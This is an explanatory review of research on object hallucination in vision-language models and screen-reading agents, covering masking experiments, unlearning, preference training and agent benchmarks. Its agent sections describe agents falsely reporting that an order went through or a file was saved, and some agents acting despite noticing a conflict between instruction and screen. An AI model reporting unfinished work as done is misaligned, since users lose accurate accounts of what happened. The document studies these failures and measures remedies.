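The paper's headline figure, a reduction of at least 40%, matches the fall in percentage points. In relative terms, the heads account for 84% to 97% of the repeated false counts. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered the rate by only two to six points. Accuracy on the neutral counting question hardly changed, except in LLaVA-OneVision, where it rose by four points.

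The heads also reduced errors about colour, such as describing a yellow banana as purple because the prompt did. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different vision encoders, and they share their two most important heads and five of their top ten. This overlap is strong evidence that the error comes from the decoder.

But the error in this experiment is copying a number from the prompt, and in a co-occurrence error, such as reporting a sink in a kitchen that has none, the prompt doesn't say that the object is there. When Rudman and colleagues ran the altered models on POPE's neutral questions, accuracy stayed the same in one model and rose by one point in the other two. If the same heads caused co-occurrence errors, it should have risen more. The experiment shows that a decoder can override a count it is able to make, which supports the decoder account of co-occurrence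 errors only by analogy. It bears more directly on questions that presuppose an object, such as the one about the logo on an absent baseball cap.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses co-occurrence errors more directly, because it uses POPE's co-occurring objects. It identifies components that promote false answers in five open models of different designs. Suppressing them reduced false reports of objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. If the encoder had simply lost the information, such a large reduction should have come with a greater loss of correct answers. However, 76% is the best case, and the components span both visual feature processing and the language model, so the result doesn't rule out a failure in visual processing.

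Xiao and colleagues make the strongest claim that the fault lies in the decoder. They describe models as "silenced" rather than "blind", arguing that visual information survives through all the layers but the language prior suppresses it. To find words that don't depend on the image, they paste something incongruous into the background, such as a car on a football pitch, and penalise words whose probability doesn't change. Combined with a step that reinforces stable image features, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on co-occurring objects from 80.1% with greedy decoding to 84.7%. The explanation is less secure than the gain, because the method treats a word's insensitivity to the pasted object as a sign that the word is false, but an image feature's stability under the same change as a sign that the object is real.

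### Errors that begin in the image features

If an encoder gives two visibly different photographs almost the same vectors, no decoder can tell them apart. This is one possible reason why leading models fail questions that people find trivial, a pattern for which *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tong and colleagues. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault. Testing that requires changing the encoder while keeping the decoder the same.

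Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, varied the quality of the visual information available to LLaVA-1.5, whose average accuracy on POPE was 84.2%. Adding noise to the image, shrinking it or using a weaker encoder lowered accuracy to between 73.9% and 82.2%, and a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Bayes' rule predicts the drop for any model. The rise is more informative because it shows that the original encoder caused some of the errors. The stronger encoder removed only about one in seven of them, though it presumably has limits of its own.

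Xu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image influenced the answer. When the model reported an absent object, its attention was slightly more concentrated than when it correctly said "no". They interpret this as the model focusing on an irrelevant region and mistaking it for the object. They also found that image and text vectors matched less well for wrong answers, averaging −0.12 against 0.16 for correct ones. But they count overlooking an object that is there as hallucination too, so we may learn little about false reports from this average. And if the encoder were mistaking something else for a sink, we would expect the match with "sink" to be too good, not too poor.

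An error can appear in the model's internal state before the model writes anything about the object. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a case where LLaVA described benches that weren't in the picture, and a linear probe on the image positions already indicated a bench. The caption's wording therefore can't fully explain that error. But this is one example, and the state of LLaVA's decoder at an image position can reflect associations learned in training as well as the encoder's output.

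Ma and colleagues show both causes in a small demonstration with three pictures in which a car gets smaller while a person stays the same size. The model's logit for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while the logit for "person" barely moved. When they changed the opening words of the text for the picture with the smallest car from "In this picture," to "On the road,", the logit for "car" rose sharply. It also rose when they replaced the picture with a blank one. A few words can therefore compensate when the encoder hardly registers a car, but they can also raise the logit when there is no car.

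### Masking the region that confuses the model

The clearest attempt to sort individual errors by cause is *Same Attention, Different Truths* (August 2026), in which Wang, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs. They first tested whether the model attends to the image less when it names an absent object. Real and false objects received about the same amount of attention in layers 20 to 27, where the decoder draws most heavily on the image.

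They then used the logit lens to examine what the model was attending to. This technique passes an intermediate state through the decoder's output layer to see which word that state would produce. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the patches it attended to yielded fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named a cell phone that wasn't there, it was attending to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't yield "phone".

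Wang and colleagues covered the patches that the model had attended to most and had it describe the photograph again. Sometimes the model stopped reporting the false object. For instance, it no longer reported a "bowl" after they covered a round, ceramic-looking area. They call this visual uncertainty. In other cases the model still reported the false object but attended to other patches, as with a "microwave" in a kitchen that had none. They attribute these errors to a contextual prior. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as errors from a contextual prior.

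Expectation may have played a part even in the two thirds of errors that masking shows depended on the confusing region. As with the tern on the beach, those errors may have depended on the scene as well. To measure how much the prior contributed, an experimenter would have to keep the region and change its surroundings.

The test can also misclassify errors in both directions. Covering part of a photograph can change the whole description, so a false word may disappear by chance, making a contextual error look like a visual one. Covering equally large patches elsewhere would show how often that happens. If the confusing region is larger than the mask, or there is a second such region, a visual error will remain and look like a contextual one.

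The remedies fit the classification reasonably well. For visual errors, Wang and colleagues keep the masked version. For contextual ones, they use the logit lens to read words from the attended patches, then add those words to the decoder's scores. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 26.8% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.4% to 24.0% in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024. Both comparisons are with greedy decoding, which avoids the problem with the contrastive methods. On a separate benchmark, LLaVA mentioned as many of the real objects as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. So for at least some errors, the model had the information it needed.

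### How the cause varies

The two sides of the dispute are partly explaining different errors. The best evidence against the decoder comes from prompts that state a false count or colour, because the model can give the right answer when asked neutrally. Evidence against the encoder is strongest for things that are small, blurred or ambiguous. Reporting a sink that isn't there can be either kind of error, depending on whether the counter is sharp and in full view or half hidden behind a chair. A confidence score can't be used to tell which, because the image and the expectation both affect the same probability.

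The proportions will also change from model to model. A sharper encoder should remove more of the errors that start with a blurry patch than of those that persist after masking. Total errors would fall, but priors would account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues' ratio describes one model from 2023, and it could be quite different in late-2026 assistants.

Most of these experiments need a model with open weights. Masking in principle does not, since anyone can cover part of a photograph and ask again, but without the attention weights they would have to guess which part to cover. Retraining a model on altered data also tests the cause, and it can change the model's co-occurrence priors without changing the photograph.

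## What changing the training shows

If learned co-occurrence causes false reports, changing what a model learns should change how often it makes them. Rohrbach and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2018 by retraining captioning systems without certain pairs of objects. Researchers now train much larger models on photographs with an object removed.

A drop in false reports doesn't by itself show that a prior has weakened. Suppose a model reports fewer absent sinks after training. If it now makes better use of the image, it should still confirm the sinks that are there. If its prior for sinks in kitchens has weakened, it will also miss some real ones, at least in blurred photographs. But it should confirm a surfboard in a kitchen as readily as before, because a kitchen never made it more likely to report one. If it has only become less likely to say "yes" to any question, it will miss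 surfboards as well as sinks. Results for objects that are present therefore matter as much as the number of false reports.

### Masking objects in familiar photographs

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built POPEv2, a successor to POPE by some of the same researchers. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many open models have trained on. In each photograph, they used a black rectangle to cover an object that filled 5% to 25% of the image, and people checked that the object was no longer visible. The model being tested answers the same question, such as "Is there a laptop in the image?", about the original and the masked version.

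LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, reported the masked object 51% of the time. In the Qwen2-VL family, from 2024, the rate rose with model size, from 5.8% at 2 billion parameters to 22.2% at 7 billion and 35.8% at 72 billion.

A black rectangle in an image is an unusual kind of absence because it may be covering an object. If a woman and a girl are looking at a black rectangle on a table, it is fair to guess that it covers a laptop, but "Yes, there is a laptop" would still be a false report.

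The model may also remember the photograph itself. Li and colleagues made similar masked images from COCO's validation set, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen in training, and its F1 score on them was higher. They conclude that models hallucinate more on images they have trained on. This comparison covers only one model, and F1 also counts missed objects, so the scores don't show how many more false reports the model made on the training images. The result also fits a co-occurrence prior rather poorly. An expectation about kitchens should affect new photographs of kitchens as much as familiar ones, so the difference suggests memory of particular pictures.

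They also found that, by the CHAIR measure, the captions in LLaVA-1.5's training data mentioned almost no objects that were absent from the images, yet the model's own captions for the same images mentioned many. So the model can't have learned most of these errors by copying false captions.

Li and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the source of the error in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained the probes to detect dogs and tested them on 177 photographs in which they had masked the dog. The probes were at least about 95% accurate at every stage, from the vision encoder to the decoder's last layer, while the model's answers were 81% accurate. They therefore attribute the error to the output layer, which turns the decoder's final vector into logits. But none of the 177 photographs shows a dog, so a probe biased towards "no" would score well, and one kind of object is a narrow basis for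 the claim.

### Unlearning the model's own mistakes

Their remedy, Obliviate, changes only that output layer, about 2% of the parameters. The model first describes images from its own training data. A program compares the result with the training captions and extracts each phrase that names an absent object, such as ", there is a chair". Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(\text{training answer}) + \alpha \sum \log p(\text{false phrase})$$

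The first term is ordinary training, and the second pushes down the probability of the false phrases. The number α has to be small, because at 0.05 the model began to do worse and sometimes repeated itself.

The table gives results before and after this training. The rates for visible objects and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Masked object reported | Visible object confirmed | d′ |
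|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% → 15.8% | 95.4% → 82.0% | 1.66 → 1.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.0% → 22.6% | 94.4% → 83.8% | 1.61 → 1.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.8% → 20.0% | 92.8% → 85.8% | 1.88 → 1.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 34.2% → 29.6% | 94.4% → 91.6% | 2.00 → 1.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5.8% → 8.4% | 88.4% → 92.2% | 2.77 → 2.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2% → 9.6% | 96.2% → 92.2% | 2.54 → 2.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8% → 9.6% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 1.97 → 2.34 |

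The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes":

$$d' = z(\text{visible objects confirmed}) - z(\text{masked objects reported})$$

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the only change is that the model has a higher threshold for answering "yes", both terms fall by the same amount and d′ stays the same.

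The training barely changes how well most of these models tell the two versions apart. LLaVA-1.5-7B's false reports fell by 35 points, but a pure shift towards "no" with the same drop in visible objects confirmed would have cut them by about 28. Qwen2-VL-2B didn't say "yes" quite often enough before the training and said it more often afterwards, which increased both its false reports and the number of visible objects it confirmed. Obliviate seems mainly to correct the balance between "yes" and "no". The 72-billion-parameter model shows the clearest gain in telling the two versions apart.

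The shift could still come from a weaker prior. Each masked photograph has the same scene and question as its original, so a lower expectation of laptops on tables would reduce "yes" answers on both. Distinguishing this from a general reluctance to say "yes" would require visible objects that don't suit their scene, and POPEv2 doesn't score those separately. Results on MME, a set of yes/no questions about images, suggest a general change. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score for reading text rose from 92.5 to 152.5 out of 200. The update to its output layer was aimed at false objects in captions, so it is unlikely to have taught the model to read better. A corrected habit of saying "yes" is a more plausible explanation.

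In captioning, a model can't reduce its errors just by saying "yes" less often, and the effect of unlearning on this task depends heavily on the model. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 46.7% to 34.7% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 15.4% to 15.2% in Qwen2-VL-72B. Li and colleagues report that more unlearning helped LLaVA, whose rate was 40.7% after training on 1,000 faulty captions and 34.7% after 12,000. They don't count the real objects that the captions still mention, though ratings of how informative the answers were rose slightly.

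### Preferring the sentence without the sink

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, start from a model's tendency to write "sink" after "kitchen", which they measure from the model's output rather than by counting pairs in its training data. An object detector finds an object in a photograph, a program masks it, and the two steps repeat until the detector finds nothing. The model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the image counts as "hallucination-inducing" for that model.

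Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 800 images that misled all the tested models from the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 families. Common false reports included sinks in bathrooms, boats by the water and trains on railway lines. Because the images were chosen for the errors they caused, the rates below don't measure how often models err on ordinary photographs.

To build training pairs, the researchers had the model write several possible next sentences after the same opening, then used an object detector to check the objects named in each. The preferred sentence names only objects the detector finds, and the rejected one names at least one it doesn't. This follows the sentence-level method of Peng and colleagues but adds masked photographs.

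They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For an image *v* and a text *x*, with preferred answer *y*⁺ and rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x,v)}\right)$$

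Here π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the ratios count. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred sentence and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Leaving the preferred sentence alone and cutting the rejected one to a quarter has the same effect, so training can lower the loss without making the model any more likely to write the true sentence.

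Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) warn that preference training often overfits to the text or even makes hallucination worse. Training on masked images carries this risk because, in a pair made from a kitchen with its sink masked, the sentence about a sink is always the wrong one. The model could do well on such pairs by hardly ever mentioning sinks. Only pairs from other kitchens, with the sink visible and something else masked, would correct this.

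These are the results on the benchmark of masked objects:

| Model | Mentioned in descriptions | "Yes" when asked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 68.6% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 28.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 67.9% → 17.5% | 69.5% → 43.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (2024) | 59.0% → 15.5% | 4.1% → 4.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 58.0% → 20.0% | 11.5% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 47.0% → 17.4% | 3.6% → 2.2% |

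Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the missing object in almost half of its descriptions, but answered "yes" only 3.6% of the time when asked whether the object was visible. It doesn't answer "no" to everything, since it correctly answers "yes" for most objects that are present in other tests. So it could usually detect that the object was missing, which is good evidence that the errors in these descriptions didn't come from a failure to recognize what was in the image.

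To test how much of the gain came from targeting the expected object, Yang and colleagues repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5-7B with objects masked at random. On Object HalBench, a standard caption test, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 52.7% to 9.3% with random masking and to 4.0% with targeted masking. Most of that improvement therefore came from training on the checked sentence pairs, regardless of which object was masked. Targeting mattered more on the masked-object benchmark, where random masking lowered mentions only to 37.2%, compared with 18.8% for targeted masking. This difference bears most directly on scene-object expectation, and it may understate the effect of targeting because some randomly masked objects are also expected ones.

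Yang and colleagues explain the gain with Bayes' rule in log-odds. Training on such images could make the evidence of absence count for more, or it could lower the prior odds of a sink given a kitchen. The results don't show which happened, because Yang and colleagues report neither how many real objects the descriptions still mention nor the answers to matching questions about visible objects. General question answering hardly changed (accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 78.5% to 77.8%), so a drastic loss of real objects is unlikely. But in one of their examples, a children's party, the trained model's description is about 40% shorter and leaves out the cup and the handbag as well as the dining table, which isn't in the image.

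In another version, Yang and colleagues added pairs of images to Peng and colleagues' method. The training raised the probability of a description given the original photograph and lowered it given the masked one. Mentions of the missing object fell to 8.6%, but scores on general tests also fell slightly. Yang and colleagues think this version makes the model more conservative because it penalises the whole description, including everything the masked photograph still shows.

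### Reweighting words and filtering examples

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, changed how much each word counts in training. They first measure how far a word depends on the image by comparing its probability *p* given the clean image with its probability *p*\* given one almost buried in noise:

$$d = \frac{p - p^{*}}{\max(p,\, p^{*})}$$

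If "counter" has a probability of 40% with the clean image and 10% with the noisy one, *d* is 0.75. Shen and colleagues call a token image-positive if *d* is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25 and image-invariant in between. The term "image-negative" is misleading, because it means only that the word becomes more likely when noise hides the image, not that the word contradicts the image. Most such words don't name objects.

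Shen and colleagues applied this measure to 500 descriptions by a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most tokens were image-invariant, including most of the words for absent objects. They take this as a sign that language causes these errors, but most of the words for real objects were image-invariant too. About 95% of absent objects were mentioned within three tokens of an image-invariant token, which is to be expected when most tokens are image-invariant. A low *d* can also have a harmless cause. In "Nintendo Wii console", the first fragment depended on the image and the following ones completed the name.

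The reweighting gives image-negative tokens more influence in training and all others less, by a factor of at most 1.65 under the default settings. With 150,000 training examples, it lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 57.0% to 48.8%. The captions mentioned 77.6% of the real objects, down from 78.7%, and were about five words shorter. However, the opposite reweighting, in favour of image-positive tokens, also lowered the rate, to 52.2%, and raised the share of real objects mentioned to 79.3%. It lowered the rate in three of the five combinations of model and data, although the theory predicts that it should do harm.

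Data filtering raises a similar doubt. Shen and colleagues ranked the same 150,000 examples by total dependence on the image, removed some and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the rest:

| Examples removed | Captions with an absent object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 78.7% |
| Random 10% | 52.8% | 78.6% |
| Random 20% | 50.4% | 78.3% |
| 20% least dependent on the image | 46.8% | 78.4% |
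| 10% most dependent on the image | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% most dependent on the image | 48.4% | 75.2% |

Removing training examples at random cut the rate of false reports by up to 6.6 points. Theories that blame risky data can't explain this drop, but it could be due to less training or to chance, since each experiment was run only once. Removing the examples most dependent on the image worked best at 10% and less well at 20%, and both times the model also reported fewer objects that were really in the image. These experiments give little support to any particular cause of false reports.

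A rival method that simply teaches the model to stop writing sooner brought the rate down to 24.4%, further than anything in the table. Its captions were 57 words long instead of 105 and mentioned 66.9% of the real objects.

### Training on objects out of context

The most informative design uses both scenes without their usual object and objects outside their usual scene. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, called PURGE. In one version, the model unlearns "yes" for pictures that show the usual surroundings without the object, and keeps learning "yes" for pictures that show the object without those surroundings. A model that had only become more reluctant to say "yes" would fail on the second group.

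On images with the object removed and its context kept, false "yes" answers fell from 56–65% to 12–23%, depending on the version and on how the images were made. Causal-HalBench, the test that replaced a skier with a bear, gives better evidence about the prior itself. Before the training, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) was 3.5 points less accurate on objects such as the skis when their usual companion was replaced. Afterwards, the drop was 0.7 points, and accuracy on these objects in the edited pictures had risen from 78.3% to 91.0%, as expected if the model depended less on context. Both figures also improved for LLaVA-1.6-7B and, by less, for Qwen3.5-9B (2026).

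Some of the other figures are hard to believe. In the PURGE experiments, LLaVA-1.6-7B confirmed only 54.5% of POPE's present objects before training. That looks far too low, because the same model, under the name LLaVA-NeXT-7B, confirmed 92.8% of the visible objects in POPEv2. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with 99.2% of POPE's "present" labels, although Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of those labels are wrong. A model that goes only by what is visible shouldn't agree so often. The trained model may have picked up the habits of COCO's annotators from the roughly 16,000 COCO examples in its training. PURGE also does not treat the drop in false answers as proof of a single cause.

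### How far the gains carry over

Nearly all of these tests use COCO's 80 object categories. Yang and colleagues trained on photographs from a different collection, Visual Genome, so their gain extends to new pictures of familiar objects. Nobody has shown that training a model on kitchens without sinks also makes it less likely to report an absent cello when it sees sheet music. The kind of training Peng and colleagues used also didn't help LLaVA-1.5 with HalluScope's loaded questions.

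Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, found a related problem in models that judge whether a video shows something abnormal. They traced wrong judgements to objects that often appear alongside words for normal or abnormal events in the pretraining data. Preference training on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning improved results on six datasets. This kind of training can therefore help with tasks other than naming objects, but Zhang and colleagues had to build new counterexamples for their task.

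## False reports by agents that read screens

An agent that operates software looks at many images during a task and acts on its interpretation of each one. The user often sees only the final message, so a false report can do damage before anyone checks it against the screen.

### From screenshot to final report

In *EVIDENT*, a test of web agents, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe how such agents usually work. A program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot, a text version of the page and a list of the actions so far. The model replies with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program carries it out in the browser and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit, which was 50 in their tests.

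Many agents also write a few sentences before each action, describing the screen and explaining what they will do next. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes the standard set-up as giving the model only the last few screenshots and actions. Each screenshot therefore drops out after a few steps, but a written summary can last until the end of the task if the system keeps one.

### A checkout page without its confirmation

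A dialog box with a "Cancel" button usually has an "OK" button too, and an online shop nearly always shows a thank-you message and an order number after a customer clicks "Place order". A model trained on records of such tasks can learn both patterns. The first is an ordinary co-occurrence prior, while the second also depends on what the agent has just done, so an agent can expect a thank-you message because of its past actions as well as what is on the page.

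Suppose an agent has to order printer ink and put the delivery date in the user's calendar. It clicks "Place order", and the page reloads with the items, the address and the total, but no thank-you message or order number. The page also shows a request for a phone number in small red text.

If 95% of such clicks succeed, the prior odds of success are 19 to 1. If this page is 100 times as likely after a failed order as after a successful one, the posterior odds are 19/100, and the probability that the order went through is about 16%. But shrinking the screenshot may make the red text illegible. If the part that is still legible is only three times as likely after a failure, the odds of success are still about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. An honest agent could then report that the order probably went through but that it can't see a confirmation. It would be false in both cases to report that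 the page shows a confirmation.

Suppose the agent wrongly writes that it has ordered the ink. At the next step, that sentence is part of its input. The agent finds "Estimated delivery: Thursday" among the order details, opens the calendar and creates an event. By then the checkout page is off the screen and may have dropped out of the agent's history. The final message reads, "I've ordered the ink, and it will arrive on Thursday." Each later step was sensible given the false sentence, so someone who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong. False objects in captions also lead to further errors, but the decoder still has the photograph when it writes the next word, whereas the agent has moved on to other images.

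### Actions that the screen does not justify

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, published in April 2026, define a hallucination relative to what the agent could have known. An action *a* counts as one if

$$\pi(a \mid s) > \pi(a^{*} \mid s) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(s,a^{*}) - Q(s,a) > \delta$$

Here *s* is the information available to the agent (the task, the screenshot and the history), π is the probability the agent gives an action, and *Q* is the expected reward of an action if the agent then acts as well as that information allows. The best action is *a*\*, and δ is a tolerance. An agent hallucinates when it prefers an action that is clearly worse than the best one. If the shop shows a thank-you message but its server loses the order, an agent that reports success has not hallucinated. Nobody can compute *Q* in practice, so human experts look at only what the agent saw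 and decide whether it hallucinated.

This definition covers an agent's actions rather than its statements, so a click that misses a correctly described button counts as a fatal hallucination. An agent that describes a button wrongly but still clicks the right place falls under "no fatal hallucination", even though its description is a false report.

Jin and colleagues sort hallucinations into eight types. Four concern perception: the state of the whole screen, the existence of an element, its attributes, and its relation to other elements. The other four concern reasoning: ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, faulty logic, and invented facts. The "element existence" type corresponds to object hallucination. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL had to return to the previous screen, reported a back arrow in an empty bottom-left corner, and clicked there. Jin and colleagues attribute such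 errors to "semantic priors". This is plausible because many Android phones have a back button in that corner, but they didn't test it by changing the rest of the screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common perception errors concerned relations between elements.

The researchers used other AI models as judges to count hallucinations. They labelled a set of agents' answers themselves and kept only the judges that named the type of error correctly often enough. Gemini 3 Flash matched the labels 81% of the time, Seed-1.8 69% and Qwen3-VL Plus 60%. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers sometimes accepted an additional label after reading the judges' reasoning. In the main test, the judges only had to say whether an answer contained a hallucination, which Gemini 3 Flash got right in 90% of the labelled cases.

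Jin and colleagues then trained three agents from 2025 on about 9,000 examples. The trained agent first describes the screen, then relates it to the task, decides what to do, acts and checks its action against its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the Gemini 3 judge found a hallucination, including results for the same training without these structured steps:

| Model | Before training | Training without the steps | Training with the steps |
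|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 35.8% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 30.9% | 21.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 30.0% | 21.7% |

The test used queries that tend to cause errors, so the rates don't measure how often these agents err in ordinary use. Because the rates cover all eight types of error, they also don't measure how often the agents report elements that don't exist. The results depend on the judge as well. With Seed-1.8 as the judge, GUI-Owl-7B's rate before training was 39.0%.

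More than half of each improvement came from the additional training itself. The structured steps account for 8 to 11 points, and describing the screen is only one of those steps. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers for following the template and choosing the right action, but not for describing the screen accurately. An agent could falsely write that a confirmation is visible and still earn the full reward if its next click was correct.

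### Failures in the software around the model

An agent can also act on false information about the screen that comes from the surrounding software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source applications. Of these, 88 (26.3%) arose during observation, when the software captures the screen and links the model's intended target to something on it.

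Shao and colleagues call one pattern within that group observation hallucination, and they found it in 13 applications. The published averages imply about 35 cases, or a tenth of all the failures. AppAgent, which operates phones, tried to tap element number 70 when the software had detected only 66. Another application, gemini-browser, declared a file saved without writing it. Shao and colleagues blame missing checks, since the software didn't compare the number with the list of elements or look for the file before accepting the report of success. A learned association between save commands and saved files might well explain the false report from gemini-browser, but associations of this kind hardly explain why AppAgent chose the number 70.

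Other failures could mislead an agent even if it reads every screenshot perfectly. An agent using UI-TARS-desktop clicked the send button in WhatsApp, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. The application cua reported a key press as successful before the screen had updated, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. At the checkout, such a delay could cause the opposite mistake, where the order succeeds but the agent sees the old page and orders the ink again.

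In 119 of the 335 cases, the software kept running but behaved wrongly. The percentages describe defects in code, not how often users encounter them. After confirming 99 failures, Shao and colleagues searched the other applications for the same mistakes and counted every match they could reproduce.

### Clicks that miss the target

Many wrong clicks involve no invented element. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) scattered unusual icons at random over Windows wallpapers and asked two small agent models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, for the coordinates of one icon. Many of the wrong answers landed just outside the target, others near a different icon, and only a few away from any icon. The requested icon was always on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether the models would report one that was missing.

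Tao and colleagues also propose a measure of confidence, the peak sharpness score (PSS). When a model writes a coordinate such as 0.71, it assigns a value to each of the ten digits that could follow the decimal point. They reason that a model that has found the target should give higher values to neighbours of the 7, such as 6 and 8, than to distant digits. When the chosen digit is between 1 and 8, however, their formula simplifies to

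$$\mathrm{PSS} = m\left(m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right)$$

where *m* is the value of the chosen digit and *v*₀ and *v*₉ are the values of 0 and 9. The neighbours cancel out, so the score depends mostly on the top value and doesn't measure the smoothness it was designed for. If the chosen digit is 0 or 9, a separate formula gives less than a quarter of the score for the same top value.

On ScreenSpot, a standard set of screenshots, the score averaged 0.59 for ShowUI-2B's correct answers, 0.54 for its near misses and 0.40 for its other errors. The standard deviations were about 0.3. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model from 2024, the averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular click is wrong.

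Cropping the screenshot around ShowUI-2B's first guess and asking again raised its overall accuracy from 75.1% to 79.0%, although accuracy on icons in mobile apps fell by 2.6 points. The overall gain suggests that some errors occur because the target is small or the screen is crowded. The main cause of errors also varies with the task. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* found that the most common problem was overlooking hidden operations on one benchmark, getting locations wrong on another, and misreading the state of the screen on a third.

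### When the requested element is absent

For *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 900 instructions that name an element that isn't on the screen. They changed a detail in valid instructions, for example by asking for a blue circular icon in the upper right corner when it was in the upper left. The prompt tells the model to answer with the coordinates [−1, −1] if the task is infeasible.

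Models from 2025 rarely responded correctly to these instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 19% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 13% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 27% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Newer agents may do better, but a total score can hide the problem. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its larger model an overall score of 80.1% on VenusBench-GD. Only 15% of the benchmark's items call for a refusal, so a model that never refused could still score about 85%.

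Huang and colleagues also built their own test, ConflictGUI, in which the screen contradicts the instruction. For example, an agent might be told to click the red button when every button is blue. GPT-5 (2025) stopped and reported the problem in 1.1% of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) did so in 11.5%. A prompt to check the instruction against the screen before acting raised the rates to 48.4% and 42.2% respectively, while GPT-5's success on feasible tasks stayed at 76.2%. The screenshots were the same, so GPT-5 must have been able to see the conflict in many of the cases it had got wrong. Some agents mentioned the conflict but acted anyway.

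Stopping is harder when the problem appears late. In 50 longer tasks, the agent could discover the conflict only after several steps, such as when it reached the page where the target should have been. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of these tasks correctly without the prompt and 12% with it.

Both benchmarks change the instruction and leave the screen unchanged. They resemble the question about the logo on a baseball cap that isn't there, because the user's words imply that the element exists. An agent that clicks a blue button when asked to click a red one may be deferring to the user, and a screen full of blue buttons doesn't suggest a red one.

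In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to removing an expected element. They covered or changed part of the screen in recorded phone tasks, or changed the goal, so that the recorded next step no longer made sense. The right response was then to go back, stop or clear the obstruction. Qwen3-VL-8B responded correctly in 13.9% of these cases, compared with 60.4% of ordinary steps. Additional training on ordinary steps alone raised its rate on altered cases only to 16.8%, while training that included altered cases raised it to 80.2%.

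The low starting figure partly reflects strict scoring. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right kind of action in 36.6% of the altered cases, so some of its failures may be no worse than pressing the home button instead of back. A covered button may also still be there, like the laptop behind a black rectangle. Hu and colleagues don't compare elements that are likely given the rest of the screen with ones that aren't.

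None of these experiments isolates a co-occurrence prior. Such a prior could explain the invented back arrow, and it could explain a false report of a confirmation, but so could other causes. To test for the prior directly, an experimenter could erase the confirmation message from some checkout pages and an unrelated item, such as a newsletter box, from others, then ask the agent neutrally whether the missing item was on the page. As in POPE, the difference between the two rates of false "yes" answers would measure the prior. The test would also need pages where the message is present, to catch agents that always answer "no".

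### Reporting that the task is done

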